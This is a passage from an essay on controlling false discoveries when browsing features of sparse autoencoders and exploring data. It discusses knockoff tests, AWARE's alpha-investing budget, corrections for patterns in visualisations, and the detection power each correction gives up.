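In this study, a "real" feature is one that helps predict the sentiment of a sentence when all the other features are known. Meeting this definition doesn't show that the model uses the feature, that any label for it is right, or that it results from training. A random network might also have many "real" features by this definition, because a feature for the word "awful" would help predict bad reviews.

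Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about the task and 75% do not. The second figure doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail the test if its signal is weak or if it carries the same information as another feature. A feature that fails could also be meaningful but unrelated to the task, as a feature for steering wheels would be to film reviews. Enkhbayar also interprets the features with the most negative W as misleading patterns, but under the method's assumptions, useless features produce some negative values by chance.

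The 10% rate is also uncertain. The guarantee requires fakes that follow the same distribution as the real features, and Enkhbayar approximated that distribution with a bell curve. SAE activations are never negative and are often zero. One of the selected features was active only 5% of the time, and a bell-shaped fake looks quite different from such a feature. Enkhbayar also used a single random seed, so another set of fakes might have led to a different list.

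### A budget for looking

All these methods test a set of features or circuits that the researcher has already chosen, but someone who browses doesn't know in advance how many tests they will make. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) presents AWARE, a tool that counts the tests while a person explores a table.

Asking people for a hypothesis at every chart would interrupt them, so AWARE assumes one:

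- A chart of the whole dataset is not a test.
- A chart with a filter tests whether the filter changes the distribution.
- Two charts with opposite filters, placed side by side, test whether the two groups differ. This replaces the earlier test of the filter.

For example, looking at the number of men and women in a census does not count as a test, but looking only at people who earn over $50,000 does. Putting that group next to the people who earn less changes the hypothesis. Users can edit or delete any hypothesis.

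AWARE uses alpha-investing, in which each test that finds nothing reduces a budget and each discovery adds to it. It can't use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which requires all the p-values before any result can be declared a discovery. With a target of 5%, the user starts with a budget of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Under one of the team's rules, a test counts as a discovery if its p-value is below about 0.0047; otherwise, the budget drops by 0.00475. A discovery adds 0.05, enough for about ten more failed tests. AWARE shows the remaining budget in a gauge and never withdraws an earlier discovery.

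A user who finds nothing in the first ten tests has used up the whole budget. The researcher who noted five features out of eighty would also run out before the end. Even if all five counted as discoveries, the total budget would be 0.0475 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.2975, enough for 62 failures, and this researcher had 75. A user who runs out should in theory stop exploring, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to explain to anyone. They suggest that new data might help but leave the problem for future work.

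The method controls a slightly different quantity from the usual false discovery rate. It limits the expected number of false discoveries divided by the sum of 0.95 and the expected number of all discoveries. In simulations with up to 64 hypotheses, the team's rules also kept the usual false discovery rate at around 5% or below.

The team then applied the rules to 115 hypotheses that people had formed while exploring census data. They treated a hypothesis as true if it passed a Bonferroni correction on the full dataset, then tested the rules on smaller samples. Two of the five rules stayed well below 5%, while the others rose as high as 9% on the largest samples. Part of the excess may come from real effects that counted as false because they were too weak to pass the Bonferroni correction. Because the hypotheses were recorded beforehand, this experiment can't show whether people who see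 the budget gauge make fewer false claims.

Search and ranking tools make comparisons for the user. *VizRec* (2018) is about software that recommends charts different from the one on screen, and it counts every candidate chart as a hypothesis. A tool that compares one chart with 50 others and then does the same for a second chart makes 100 tests, even if the user sees only the top result each time. Likewise, a tool that ranks thousands of features by how closely they are associated with a mistake makes thousands of tests.

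### Many patterns on one page

In *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (2023), Savvides, Henelius and colleagues distinguish comparisons within a view, such as the different patterns someone considers on one page, from comparisons between views. Their earlier paper, *Significance of Patterns in Data Visualisations* (2019), shows how to correct for both.

One of its examples is a graph of carbon monoxide levels on a Tuesday in March 2004, which rose sharply between 7 and 9 in the morning. Compared with the same two hours on other weekdays, the rise had a p-value of 0.03. But someone looking at the graph could have noticed a rise at any other time, so the team looked for the most unusual two-hour rise on each of the other days. About two-thirds of those days had one at least as unusual, so the corrected p-value was 0.67.

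This method accounts for overlapping patterns, such as a rise from 7 to 9 and one from 8 to 10, which a Bonferroni correction would treat as entirely separate. For a dashboard, the equivalent would be to find the clearest theme on each of many random pages and compare those themes with the one the researcher noticed.

To correct for the number of views, Savvides and colleagues multiply the p-values in the first view by 2, in the second by 4, in the third by 8, and so on. This allows an unlimited number of views, but the factor reaches 1,024 by the tenth. A researcher who opened eighty features would have almost no chance of finding anything significant in the later ones.

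Their method also lets the researcher build earlier findings into the baseline. In a sample of 90 people from a census, marriage was significantly related to high income, but education and sex were not. When the team compared the sample with random data that preserved the link between marriage and income, nothing in the sample stood out any more. Researchers could use this approach for features. They already know that many features respond to single words, so they could build decoys with that property and look for features that do something more.

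### Turning a glance into a hypothesis

AWARE's default hypotheses work fairly well for bar charts because applying a filter implies an obvious comparison, but opening a page of snippets doesn't. A tool could assume that anyone who opens a page is testing whether its snippets are more alike than those on a random network's page, then measure their similarity automatically. But greater similarity would only show that the snippets have something in common, not that the common theme is steering. AWARE's test is similarly limited, since it can show that a filter changes the distribution of customers across five regions but not which regions differ.

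It is also unclear when a look counts as a test. Zhao and colleagues say that viewing a chart is not a test if the user draws no conclusion from it and it doesn't influence what they look at next. Their example of a short session could include anywhere from two to four tests. Software can record that someone closed a page after three seconds, but not whether they rejected an idea or were just bored.

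It may be easier to ask for a hypothesis only when the researcher wants to keep a finding. *SHEVA* (De Almeida, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that can store a series of hypothesis tests and run it later on new datasets. A feature browser could similarly store the labels a researcher keeps and test them on new text.

### The price in missed discoveries

Every correction makes real patterns harder to find. Suppose a label describes a real pattern, and its test result averages three standard errors above what chance would produce. The probability of detecting the pattern depends heavily on which correction is used.

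| Correction, with a 5% target | p-value needed | Chance of detecting the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 91% |
| Alpha-investing, with the rule described above | 0.0047 | 66% |
| Bonferroni for 80 looks | 0.0006 | 41% |
| Doubling the penalty with each view, at the tenth view | 0.00005 | 18% |

Setting data aside also makes real differences harder to detect. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a test on all the data has a 99% chance of detecting a real difference. Splitting the data in half and requiring the difference to be significant in both halves lowers that chance to 76%. This is one reason they prefer a running budget to a holdout.

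That argument is much weaker for someone studying a model, because they can usually collect more text without giving any up. With four times as many passages, the pattern in the table would be six standard errors above chance, and even a test with the Bonferroni correction for 80 looks would miss it less than 1% of the time. A running budget, like a reusable holdout, makes more sense when the data are hard to replace.

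More text also makes it easier to beat a baseline that is too weak. If the test were only whether a "Stark" feature in a random network is related to the word, the feature would pass any of these corrections. Comparing it with features from as few as 19 other random networks would show that it is not unusual.
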